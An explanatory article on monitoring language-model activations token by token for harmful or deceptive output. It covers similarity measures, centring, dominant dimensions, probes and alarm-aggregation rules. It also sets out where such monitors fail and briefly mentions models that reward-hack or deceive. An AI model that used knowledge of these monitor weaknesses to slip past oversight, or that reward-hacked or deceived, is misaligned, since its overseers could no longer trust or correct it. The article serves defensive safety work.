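# Monitoring activation similarity token by token during text generation as a safety signal

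## How a language model generates text and what its activations are

Activation monitoring is a safety technique for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. While the model generates an answer, a small additional program checks the numbers the model computes to produce each token (a word or a piece of one) and raises an alarm if they resemble numbers that researchers have linked to harmful or deceptive text. The simplest version compares them with a stored reference and outputs one similarity score per token. Companies already use more elaborate versions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors on a model's internal activity that run "at every sampled token" and pass suspicious cases to slower automated reviewers.

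### One short answer, step by step

When a user asks a language model "Which planet is the largest?", it might answer "Jupiter is the largest." Before the model processes the question, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The question becomes about six tokens, though the exact split varies by model. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

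The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, in this case a list of 8,192 numbers, and sends it through a stack of 80 layers. *POP* (2026), a paper on making this computation cheaper, writes one layer as two additions:

$$y_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(x_l, K_l^{\text{past}}, V_l^{\text{past}})$$

$$x_{l+1} = y_l + \mathrm{FFN}(y_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms the result for this token alone. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector that leaves layer 40 includes what the previous 39 layers added.

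The vector a layer outputs for a token is the token's activation at that layer, also called a hidden state. This model therefore produces 80 activations per token, or about 655,000 numbers. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model used in several of the experiments below, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to human readers as lists of raw numbers.

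The model processes all the tokens of the question together, in a phase that engineers call prefill. At the end of it, the model turns the last token's final activation into one number $z_i$ (a logit) for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and converts these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose it picks "Jupiter". Decoding begins when the model processes "Jupiter" by itself through all 80 layers. This produces 80 new activations and the probabilities for the second token of the answer. The system appends each new token to the sequence and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition (*FlowPrefill*, 2026).

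Attention needs information about earlier tokens at every step. To avoid recomputing it, each layer derives two smaller sets of numbers from every token's vector, a key (which later tokens are matched against) and a value (which they use if the match is good), and stores both in the key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the cache size as roughly 320 KiB per token for a model of the Llama 3.1 70B type. A server normally overwrites the activations once the next layer has used them. Keeping all 80 activation vectors, one per layer, would take about 1.25 MiB per token, four times the size of the cache. A monitor must therefore read the activations during generation, or someone must run the text through the model again later.

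In a standard Transformer, each layer produces one activation per token. A looped Transformer, which OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses, passes each token through the same block of layers several times (Fortune, 2026). Each layer in that block therefore produces several activations per token, and the monitor's developer has to choose which pass to read.

### What "per-token", "real-time" and "internal" mean

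"Per-token" means one score for each decoding step, usually computed from one or a few layers. The score reflects the earlier text as well as the current token, because attention has already mixed that text into the activations. Even at a word with little meaning of its own, such as "the", the activation depends on the question and the response so far.

"Real-time" means that the monitor produces a score before the answer is complete. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor for harmful dialogue, defines a strict version called "same-pass" monitoring. At step $t$ the monitor may use the current activation, a stored summary of the prompt and its own earlier values, but it may not trigger another pass through the model. The activation at step $t$ exists before the software picks token $t$, so a fast enough monitor can withhold that token from the reader. But a fast score does not guarantee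 a fast response. In August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged a concern.

"Internal" means that the numbers come from the vectors between the layers, rather than from the text or the final probabilities. The term does not imply that the monitor has found an intention or a belief.

### What counts as a hit, and how to count errors

Harmful output is text that gives someone real help in hurting people or that directly hurts its reader, such as encouragement to self-harm. The operator's policy defines exactly what counts as harmful, which can include polite, accurate text.

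Deceptive output is text that would lead its reader to believe something the model represents as false. Mistakes do not count, so deception cannot be identified from the words alone, which makes it harder to label than harm.

Suppose an operator tests a monitor on 1,000 responses, of which human reviewers have judged 100 harmful. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
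|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless responses | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Both figures are per response. A false positive rate of 5% per token would be far worse, since a response can have hundreds of tokens.

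Whether a 5% false alarm rate is low enough also depends on how rare harmful responses are. If only 10 in 10,000 responses are harmful, the same monitor raises 8 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful responses but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *AERIC* reports 0.7143 on DiaSafety, a set of dialogue responses whose safety often depends on context, so its monitor ranks about 71 in 100 pairs of harmful and harmless responses correctly. That figure uses the score at the end of each response, so it doesn't measure how early the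 monitor could have raised an alarm. A monitor can also have a respectable AUROC but a poor detection rate at a tolerable false positive rate.

### What else a monitor could watch

A classifier that examines the prompt runs before decoding starts, when stopping a bad request takes the least computation. But it has no access to the answer, and the model may refuse a request that looks dangerous or give a dangerous answer to one that looks innocent. *GAVEL* (2026), which proposes rule-based monitoring of activations, similarly notes that instructions and intentions can be obscured or latent in text.

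Operators can also check the finished answer, commonly with a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts or responses for safety. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that examining outputs in isolation left vulnerabilities in an earlier defence, and its classifiers evaluate each response together with the conversation around it. If the text appears on screen as the model generates it, the reader may have all of it before a check of the finished answer is complete. Streaming guards check the text as it is generated, but they need a second model running alongside the first.

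Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of planned misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better than monitoring a model's actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers at several AI companies and research institutes, recommends the method but warns that it may be fragile. The warning now has some support from the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Activations, by contrast, exist whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

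The method most similar to activation monitoring tracks the model's output probabilities, usually summarised as entropy, $H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and a model can be quite certain of the next token in a harmful answer. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues use a more specific measure, subtracting the average logit of words typical of refusal from that of words typical of compliance at each step. They tested four models against three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), with 720 harmful requests in all. This margin, averaged over the first five tokens, separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.771.

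The margin also agreed with a refusal-related direction in the activations in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack, so the two methods overlap. They are not equivalent, because the probabilities at a given step depend only on the last layer's activation and don't reflect anything that the middle layers represented but the last layer dropped.

### Why the activations appeal

A monitor can use the activations the model already computes, with very little extra arithmetic. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) explains that memory traffic, rather than calculation, tends to limit decoding for small and moderate numbers of simultaneous requests. Comparing two vectors of a few thousand numbers each adds little to that traffic.

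An alarm can also come early. When *AERIC* tested its monitor on collections of harmful requests, the monitor withheld on average between 24 and 42 answer tokens that the reader would otherwise have seen. But with Qwen3-8B on HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, it had flagged 57.5% of cases by the eighth token and only 64.4% by the sixty-fourth. Such early alarms suggest that the monitor was largely recognising harmful requests, which a prompt classifier might have done as well.

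*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) provides better evidence that a warning can develop while the model is answering. Reward hacking means meeting the literal terms of a scoring rule while defeating its purpose. Signals of it often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output, although the experiments covered one benchmark and a limited set of model families.

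The weakest part of the case for monitoring activations is the common claim that they reveal things the text does not. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) had models answer two-option questions with and without an intervention, such as a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. A monitor then had to predict whether the intervention had changed the answer. One version used the activations from the original run. Others used activations that the same model computed when given a transcript that the researchers had paraphrased, put into a different chat format, or preceded with a new system prompt.

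For Qwen3-14B, the original states gave an AUROC of 0.96, the reformatted transcript 0.95 and the paraphrase 0.88. Across all settings, the original states' advantage over the best alternative was at most 0.014. The advantage was larger on cases where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, so the original states do contain some extra information, but only a little, at least for one-token answers without written reasoning. These monitors also use the whole context instead of producing a score per token.

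Activation monitors are still useful. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that simple trained monitors were competitive with text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a good reason to combine them. But the main reasons to read activations are compute and timing.

### Who can run such a monitor

Reading activations requires access to the model's internal computation. The company that serves a model has this access, and so does anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines, as the academic groups above did with Qwen and Gemma models. An ordinary API customer receives only text and, from some providers, the probabilities of a few top-ranked tokens. Those probabilities are not enough even for the probability-based method of Park and colleagues, which needs the full set of logits or the probabilities of particular words.

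Customers therefore depend on what operators choose to build and disclose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, small classifiers trained on activations, as the first layer of its internal monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI designed these probes to catch as many risks as possible, accepting some false alarms, and that a random 5% of the activity they clear still goes on to further review. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to a model-based reviewer. The outlet attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

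## What a similarity score between activations measures

A similarity score reduces the several thousand numbers in a token's activation to one by comparing the activation with a reference, using a formula such as cosine similarity. The score's meaning depends on both the reference and the formula. A cosine of 0.9 can be strong evidence of a match in one set-up and no evidence in another.

### Four ways to compare vectors

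Let $h$ be the activation and $v$ the reference, both lists of $d$ numbers. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

$$h \cdot v = \sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i v_i$$

The length of a vector, or its norm, is $\|h\| = \sqrt{h \cdot h}$. Dividing the dot product by the length of the reference gives the projection, which is how far the activation extends in the reference's direction. Dividing by the activation's length as well gives the cosine of the angle between the two:

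$$\mathrm{proj}_v(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|} \qquad\qquad \cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

Mahalanobis distance needs a set of examples instead of a single vector. It measures how far the activation lies from the set's centre $\mu$, in units of the set's own spread:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

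Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies across the examples and which dimensions vary together. Suppose a set centred on zero has a standard deviation of 10 in its first dimension and 1 in its second, with no correlation between them. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both 10 units from the centre in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10, so the first point is typical of the set and the second is an extreme outlier.

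| Measure | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | The activation's extent along the reference, multiplied by the reference's length | Everything at right angles to the reference |
| Projection | The activation's extent along the reference | The reference's length, and everything at right angles to it |
| Cosine | The angle | Both lengths |
| Mahalanobis distance | How unusual the activation is for the set | The direction in which it departs from the centre |

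For a reference of (2, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) have dot products of 6 and 12 and projections of 3 and 6, but both have a cosine of 0.6. If the second activation is longer because the model represents the same content more strongly, the cosine does not reflect that difference.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of activations. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) note in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that people who use cosine usually assume that direction carries the meaning and length does not. They add that in practice cosine sometimes works better than the plain dot product and sometimes worse. Ignoring length may be reasonable because many language models rescale each vector before a layer uses it. But length may also matter, because each layer adds its output to the running vector, so it is harder for later layers to change a long activation's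 direction. An operator can check whether length matters by testing both measures on the same labelled data, with almost no extra work.

### Choosing a reference

The same formula gives very different information depending on the reference.

| Reference | What the score measures | Another reason for the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means direction | Whether the activation leans towards one set of examples or the other | The two sets also differed in topic, wording or format |
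| Centre of a harmful or benign set | Whether the activation resembles that set | All activations from that layer resemble each other |
| Previous token's activation | How much the activation changed in one step | A different kind of word came next |
| All earlier activations | Whether the model has returned to an earlier state | It has settled on a correct answer |

The difference-of-means direction is the usual choice when developers want to detect a particular property. They can build it in five steps:

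1. Collect two sets of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest, such as harmful and harmless answers to similar questions.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activation at one chosen layer and token position.
3. Average the activations of each set to get two centres, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$.
4. Subtract one from the other: $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$.
5. During decoding, compute the projection of each new activation onto $v$, or its cosine with $v$.

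Averaging smooths out variation among the texts in each set, and subtraction removes what the two sets share. Any remaining difference between the sets ends up in $v$, whether or not the developers intended it.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran into this problem with true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used simple templates such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated clearly within each template, but in opposite directions, so a reference built from the first template would tend to rank false statements above true ones in the second. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may strongly represent some other feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both templates.

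Harm also has more than one direction. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied AI agents that use software tools and built one direction for openly harmful content and another for unsafe tool use, where no single message looks harmful but the action does not fit the tool, the user's authorisation or the source of the instruction. They used pairs of safe and unsafe transcripts. The transcripts in each tool-use pair had the same messages and final action and differed only in the description of the tool. In general-purpose models, projection onto the tool-use direction ranked the unsafe transcript above the safe one in up to 98% of pairs. When they made the same edit to the description of a tool the agent never called, ranking accuracy fell to near chance, which is good evidence that the direction reflected more than the edit itself.

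The cosine between the two directions was close to zero through most layers. To check whether unstable estimates explained this, Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each risk in half and compared the directions from the two halves. Those cosines reached 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model. The directions were stable and differed from each other, so a monitor with only the harmful-content direction could miss much unsafe tool use. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal across 11 datasets. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked the ability or the request was unclear.

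A set's centre is useful when developers have many examples of normal behaviour but few of the behaviour they fear. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, averaged activations from ordinary conversations, found the directions in which they varied most, and measured how much of a new activation lay outside those directions. Their method rates the safety of whole models, not individual tokens, but a monitor could use the same calculation at every step. TrajGuard, a monitor described in the section on harmful output, uses Mahalanobis distance. A large distance from normal conversations shows only that the text is unusual for that set, so a harmless poem in a language missing from the examples might score as high as a dangerous recipe.

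When the reference is the previous token's activation, the score measures change from one token to the next, and much of that change is routine. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, words in the same sentence were no more similar to each other than randomly chosen words. A sudden drop in the score may therefore reflect only an ordinary transition, such as a comma after a noun. Lin and colleagues get more information from successive activations by comparing the direction of each step with the direction leading away from the benign set. If the angle between the two is below 90 degrees, the activation is moving further from normal behaviour.

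Comparing each activation with all earlier ones can reveal repetition. The best illustration is an informal Hugging Face forum post, *Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair*. Its author asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair a program with five interdependent bugs, saved an activation from layer 27 every 50 tokens, and recorded the highest cosine similarity between the latest activation and any earlier one. In several runs, the score rose before the text began to loop. In two reproducible cases, it detected that the model was stuck in a loop while the text still varied enough to evade detectors that search for repeated phrases and code.

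But the score was also high when the model had found a correct solution and was keeping to it. When high scores triggered an extra prompt, the repair succeeded in 2 of 8 runs, compared with 3 of 8 without the prompts. With one model, one task and so few runs, that difference could easily be chance. A high score would still be ambiguous with more runs, because a stable state can be good or bad. The score also doesn't measure harm, since a model could write a dangerous answer without repeating itself or repeat a harmless one.

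### Why unrelated activations look alike

The cosine similarity between two activations can come almost entirely from a component they share. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100, and each has a length of $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the shared component, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

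Real activations also have a shared part, which pushes them into a narrow cone on one side of the origin. Researchers call this anisotropy. When Ethayarajh sampled random words from GPT-2, the average cosine between their activations was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If activations pointed equally in all directions, the average would be 0.

A simple formula connects the cone to the size of the shared part. If each activation is a common vector plus an individual part that is $r$ times as long, and the individual parts are at right angles to the common vector and to each other, then

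$$\cos = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

In the example above, $r$ is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.99. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured a ratio like $r$ in GPT-2, using the average activation for each type of token, and found about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. By the formula, these ratios give cosines of 0.61 and 0.92, not far from what Ethayarajh found, although individual activations vary more than averages do. Gemma-2, a newer model, had ratios of 0.6 to 0.7 in its deeper layers, so it also has a cone.

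The source of the shared part is less clear. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarises research on a related case, the vectors that represent vocabulary entries at the model's output. Those vectors spread almost evenly around their own centre, and researchers have recently attributed the shift of that centre to Adam, a standard training algorithm. That explanation may not apply to activations in the middle layers.

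A developer can correct for the part that all activations share by centring them, which means averaging activations from a large sample of text and subtracting that average from every activation before computing the cosine. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters in Pythia-160m, a small research model, from 0.362 to 0.002. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compared average activations from groups of agents at successive points in time. Centring reduced the cosine between neighbouring points from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39, so most of the apparent stability came from the shared part. Those points were much further apart than successive tokens, but if a monitor computes an uncentred cosine of 0.96 between one token and the next, that score could also come mostly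 from the shared part.

The shared part pushes the cosine between two activations towards 1, but it can push the cosine between an activation and a difference-of-means direction towards 0. This is because the subtraction in step 4 removes the shared part from the reference, while the activation still contains it and is longer as a result. In the example, the difference between the two vectors is (0, 1, −1). The cosine of (10, 1, 0) with that direction is 0.07 before centring and 0.71 after.

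The average used for centring should come from a large separate sample, preferably in the same chat format that the monitor will see. If a developer centres the two example vectors on their own average, (10, 0.5, 0.5), their cosine becomes −1 instead of 0. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that if $K$ vectors are equally long after being centred on their own average, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, whatever they represent.

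Centring can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared the distances between a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it for comparisons within a single type of group. The researchers needed those comparisons, so they did not centre. A developer should test centring on the intended detection task before adopting it.

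### How a few dimensions can dominate

The cosine is a sum of $d$ terms, one per dimension, so each dimension's contribution is easy to calculate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated these contributions for four language models with 768 dimensions each, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of one model, XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the dominant dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

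A dimension like this can distort a score in two ways. If its value is large but constant, it raises every cosine by a similar amount, and centring removes it. If its value varies widely from token to token, it also determines which pairs look similar, even after centring. To measure the second effect, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, cosines computed without the top three dimensions explained only 23% of the variation in the originals. In BERT's layer 11, deleting one dimension reduced this figure to less than 5%. The cosines in early layers hardly changed.

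The dominant dimensions were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions, and they correlated strongly with punctuation and position in the text. If a monitor scores every token, its scores could therefore drift as a response gets longer or jump at each full stop, with no change in meaning.

Larger models have a more extreme version of the problem. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few values up to 100,000 times larger than others, and these values stayed nearly constant whatever the input. In LLaMA2-7B they occurred in just two dimensions, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Raw cosines at those tokens would depend almost entirely on two numbers out of 4,096. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such values as pervasive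 and trace their appearance to a single input channel in one feed-forward network. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in Gemma-3 they exceeded the range of a common 16-bit number format and became infinite.

Standardising deals with dimensions that vary too much. For each dimension, the developer subtracts the average $\mu_i$ and divides by the standard deviation $s_i$, both measured on a large sample:

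$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{s_i}$$

Standardising makes every dimension vary by a similar amount. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, cosines computed after standardising agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions. The ordinary distance from the centre after full whitening is the Mahalanobis distance. A drawback of both methods is that dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies dimensions that contain little except noise.

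*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity in BERT understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements, even after controlling for words with several meanings. Because a per-token monitor constantly scores frequent words, the safest course is to compare scores for the same kinds of token in harmful and harmless text.

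### Why 0.3 has no fixed meaning

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to a right angle. To see why, fix one direction of length 1 and pick another at random. Rotate the space so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

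$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For $d = 4096$ this is 1/64, or about 0.016. By that standard, a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the chance level and unlikely to be a coincidence.

Activations don't use all their dimensions equally. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the activations in its study of true and false statements had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. As a rough guide, the chance level within 100 dimensions is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.3 would be only three times chance. The part that activations share matters even more. In the middle layers of GPT-2, random words have a raw cosine of about 0.6, so a value of 0.3 between two activations would mean they were unusually different.

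The same similarity score can also mean something different in another model or layer. Steck and colleagues showed how arbitrary a cosine can be in a simple case, recommender systems that predict what users will like from the dot products of two sets of learned vectors. Under one standard training objective, a dimension can be three times larger in one set and three times smaller in the other without changing any prediction, but the cosines within each set change. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but tripling the first dimension gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. In an extreme case, every item had a cosine of 0 with every other item, although the predictions were as good as before.

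Their proof covers only linear models, and a second training objective gave unique cosines. They expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers may scale their dimensions differently. For text embeddings, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) likewise concludes that cosine's reliability depends on each model's geometry.

A developer can interpret a similarity score by comparing it with scores for ordinary text, collected from the same model and layer with the same reference and centring. A score of 0.3 is unusual if it is higher than 99.9% of those scores, but not if it is near the middle. Ethayarajh used a simple version of this idea by subtracting the average cosine similarity between random words at each layer. He gives the example of a layer where that average is 0.99. A cosine of 0.95 there would mean that two activations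 were less alike than those of random words typically are. Developers should collect the ordinary-text scores again whenever they update the model.

Comparing two references is just as risky as comparing scores. Suppose a developer builds one direction for lies in sales conversations and another for lies in medical advice, and the cosine between them is 0.1. The two may still rank answers in much the same order if they agree in the few dimensions where activations vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore weighted each dimension by its variation in the test data:

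$$\cos_{\Sigma}(a, b) = \frac{a^{\top} \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top} \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top} \Sigma\, b}}$$

They trained directions on one kind of truthfulness data and tested them on another. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to 24 datasets and three models. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The formula multiplies by $\Sigma$, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse, because the formula compares two directions rather than two activations. The weighted cosine requires labelled data from the new setting, which a developer may not have.

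### A linear probe is also a dot product

The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant (the bias) and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. Since $\sigma$ never changes the order of scores, the probe ranks activations by their dot product with $w$. The weights act as the reference. Compared with a cosine score, the probe keeps the activation's length, and training determines the direction.

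Standardising fits into the same formula. Jiao and Anderson standardise each dimension before applying their probe, but they would get identical scores from the raw activation by dividing each weight by its dimension's standard deviation $s_i$ and adjusting the bias. Centring alone affects only the bias, because $v \cdot (h - \mu) = v \cdot h - v \cdot \mu$ and the last term is the same for every token. It therefore never changes how tokens rank by dot product, but it can change how they rank by cosine, because it changes each activation's length by a different factor.

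The difference of means is close to a probe as well. Marks and Tegmark used it as one directly, with $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, and also tried a version that corrects for the spread of the data:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes the spread within each set. The correction can have a large effect. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by 1 in each of two independent dimensions, and each set has a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The plain difference weights both dimensions equally, so noise in the first hides most of the signal in the second. If both sets are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.56, barely above chance. The corrected version gives the first dimension a hundredth of the second's weight, which raises the AUROC to 0.76.

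Comparing Mahalanobis distances also yields the corrected direction. If a monitor takes the squared distance to the harmless centre and subtracts the squared distance to the harmful one, using the same $\Sigma$ for both, the terms that are quadratic in $h$ cancel, leaving twice the dot product of $h$ with the corrected direction, plus a constant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that for bell-shaped sets with the same spread, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, also finds this direction given enough data. Under those conditions, no other score has a higher AUROC.

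Real data rarely meet those conditions, and estimating $\Sigma$ is hard. For 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than a few thousand examples can determine. A common solution is to add a constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry before inverting the matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction moves back towards the plain difference of means, which requires only two averages. Using the difference of means alone may also lose little accuracy. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes based on it classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression.

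## From a stream of scores to an alarm

A monitor that computes one similarity score per token still needs a rule for raising an alarm. A technical word in a harmless sentence may produce a single very high score, while a harmful passage may score only moderately for dozens of tokens. An aggregation rule combines the scores from several tokens into one value, which the monitor compares with a threshold.

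### The monitoring loop

Before decoding starts, the operator chooses a threshold $\theta$ and sets the monitor's stored state, normally to zero. At each decoding step $t$, the monitor then works through five steps:

1. Read the activation $h_t$ at the chosen layer.
2. Compute the similarity score $s_t$ between $h_t$ and the reference.
3. Combine $s_t$ with the stored state to get an updated value $m_t$.
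4. Compare $m_t$ with $\theta$.
5. If $m_t$ is below $\theta$, let generation continue. Otherwise, raise an alarm and take whatever action the operator has chosen.

The alarm time is the first step at which the value reaches the threshold:

$$\tau = \min\{t : m_t \ge \theta\}$$

Statisticians call this a stopping rule, because the decision at step $t$ uses only the scores available by then. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version, which skips step 3 and raises an alarm at the first score that crosses the threshold. Most of the paper's scores came from separate verifier models, but the rule works for any stream of scores.

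The operator also has to decide when to reset the state. If it resets with every response, a long harmless conversation can't affect the next answer, but weak evidence spread over several answers never adds up.

### Five aggregation rules

The maximum keeps the highest score so far:

$$m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, s_t)$$

This is equivalent to comparing each score with the threshold separately, so the monitor doesn't need to store anything.

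A sliding mean averages the last $M$ scores, which the monitor must store:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} s_{t-j}$$

An exponential moving average (EMA) gives the newest score a weight $\alpha$ and shrinks everything older by the same factor at each step. It stores one number:

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

A persistence rule counts consecutive scores above the threshold and raises an alarm when the count $c_t$ reaches $k$. It stores only the count:

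$$c_t = \begin{cases} c_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } s_t \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with $k = 2$ for a guard model that checks text as it is generated. TrajGuard, covered in the next section, combines a sliding window with a persistence rule.

Cumulative-sum detection (CUSUM), long used in industrial quality control, adds up how far the scores exceed an allowance $a$:

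$$m_t = \max(0,\; m_{t-1} + s_t - a)$$

It also stores one number. A common choice for $a$ is halfway between the average score of harmless tokens and that of harmful ones, so that the sum tends to fall during harmless text and rise during harmful text. Without the floor at zero, 500 harmless tokens could push the sum so low that a harmful passage would need hundreds of tokens to bring it back up.

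To see how an EMA behaves, take a weight of 0.2, a threshold of 0.35 and a starting value of 0. A lone score of 1 raises the average to 0.2. If the following scores are 0, it falls to 0.16, then 0.128, and there is no alarm. A steady score of 0.6 gives 0.12, 0.216, 0.293 and 0.354, so the alarm comes at the fourth token. In general, a steady score $s$ gives

$$m_t = s\,\bigl(1 - (1-\alpha)^t\bigr)$$

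The value approaches $s$ but never exceeds it, so a passage that steadily scores 0.3 would never trigger this monitor, however long it was.

The table compares the five rules on three invented streams, assuming that all earlier scores were 0.

| Rule and setting | A lone 1 | Steady 0.6 | 1 and 0 alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, threshold 0.7 | Alarm at token 1 | No alarm | Alarm at token 1 |
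| Mean of 4 scores, threshold 0.35 | No alarm | Alarm at token 3 | Alarm at token 3 |
| EMA, weight 0.2, threshold 0.35 | No alarm | Alarm at token 4 | Alarm at token 5 |
| Persistence, 3 in a row above 0.5 | No alarm | Alarm at token 3 | No alarm |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.3, threshold 1 | No alarm | Alarm at token 4 | Alarm at token 3 |

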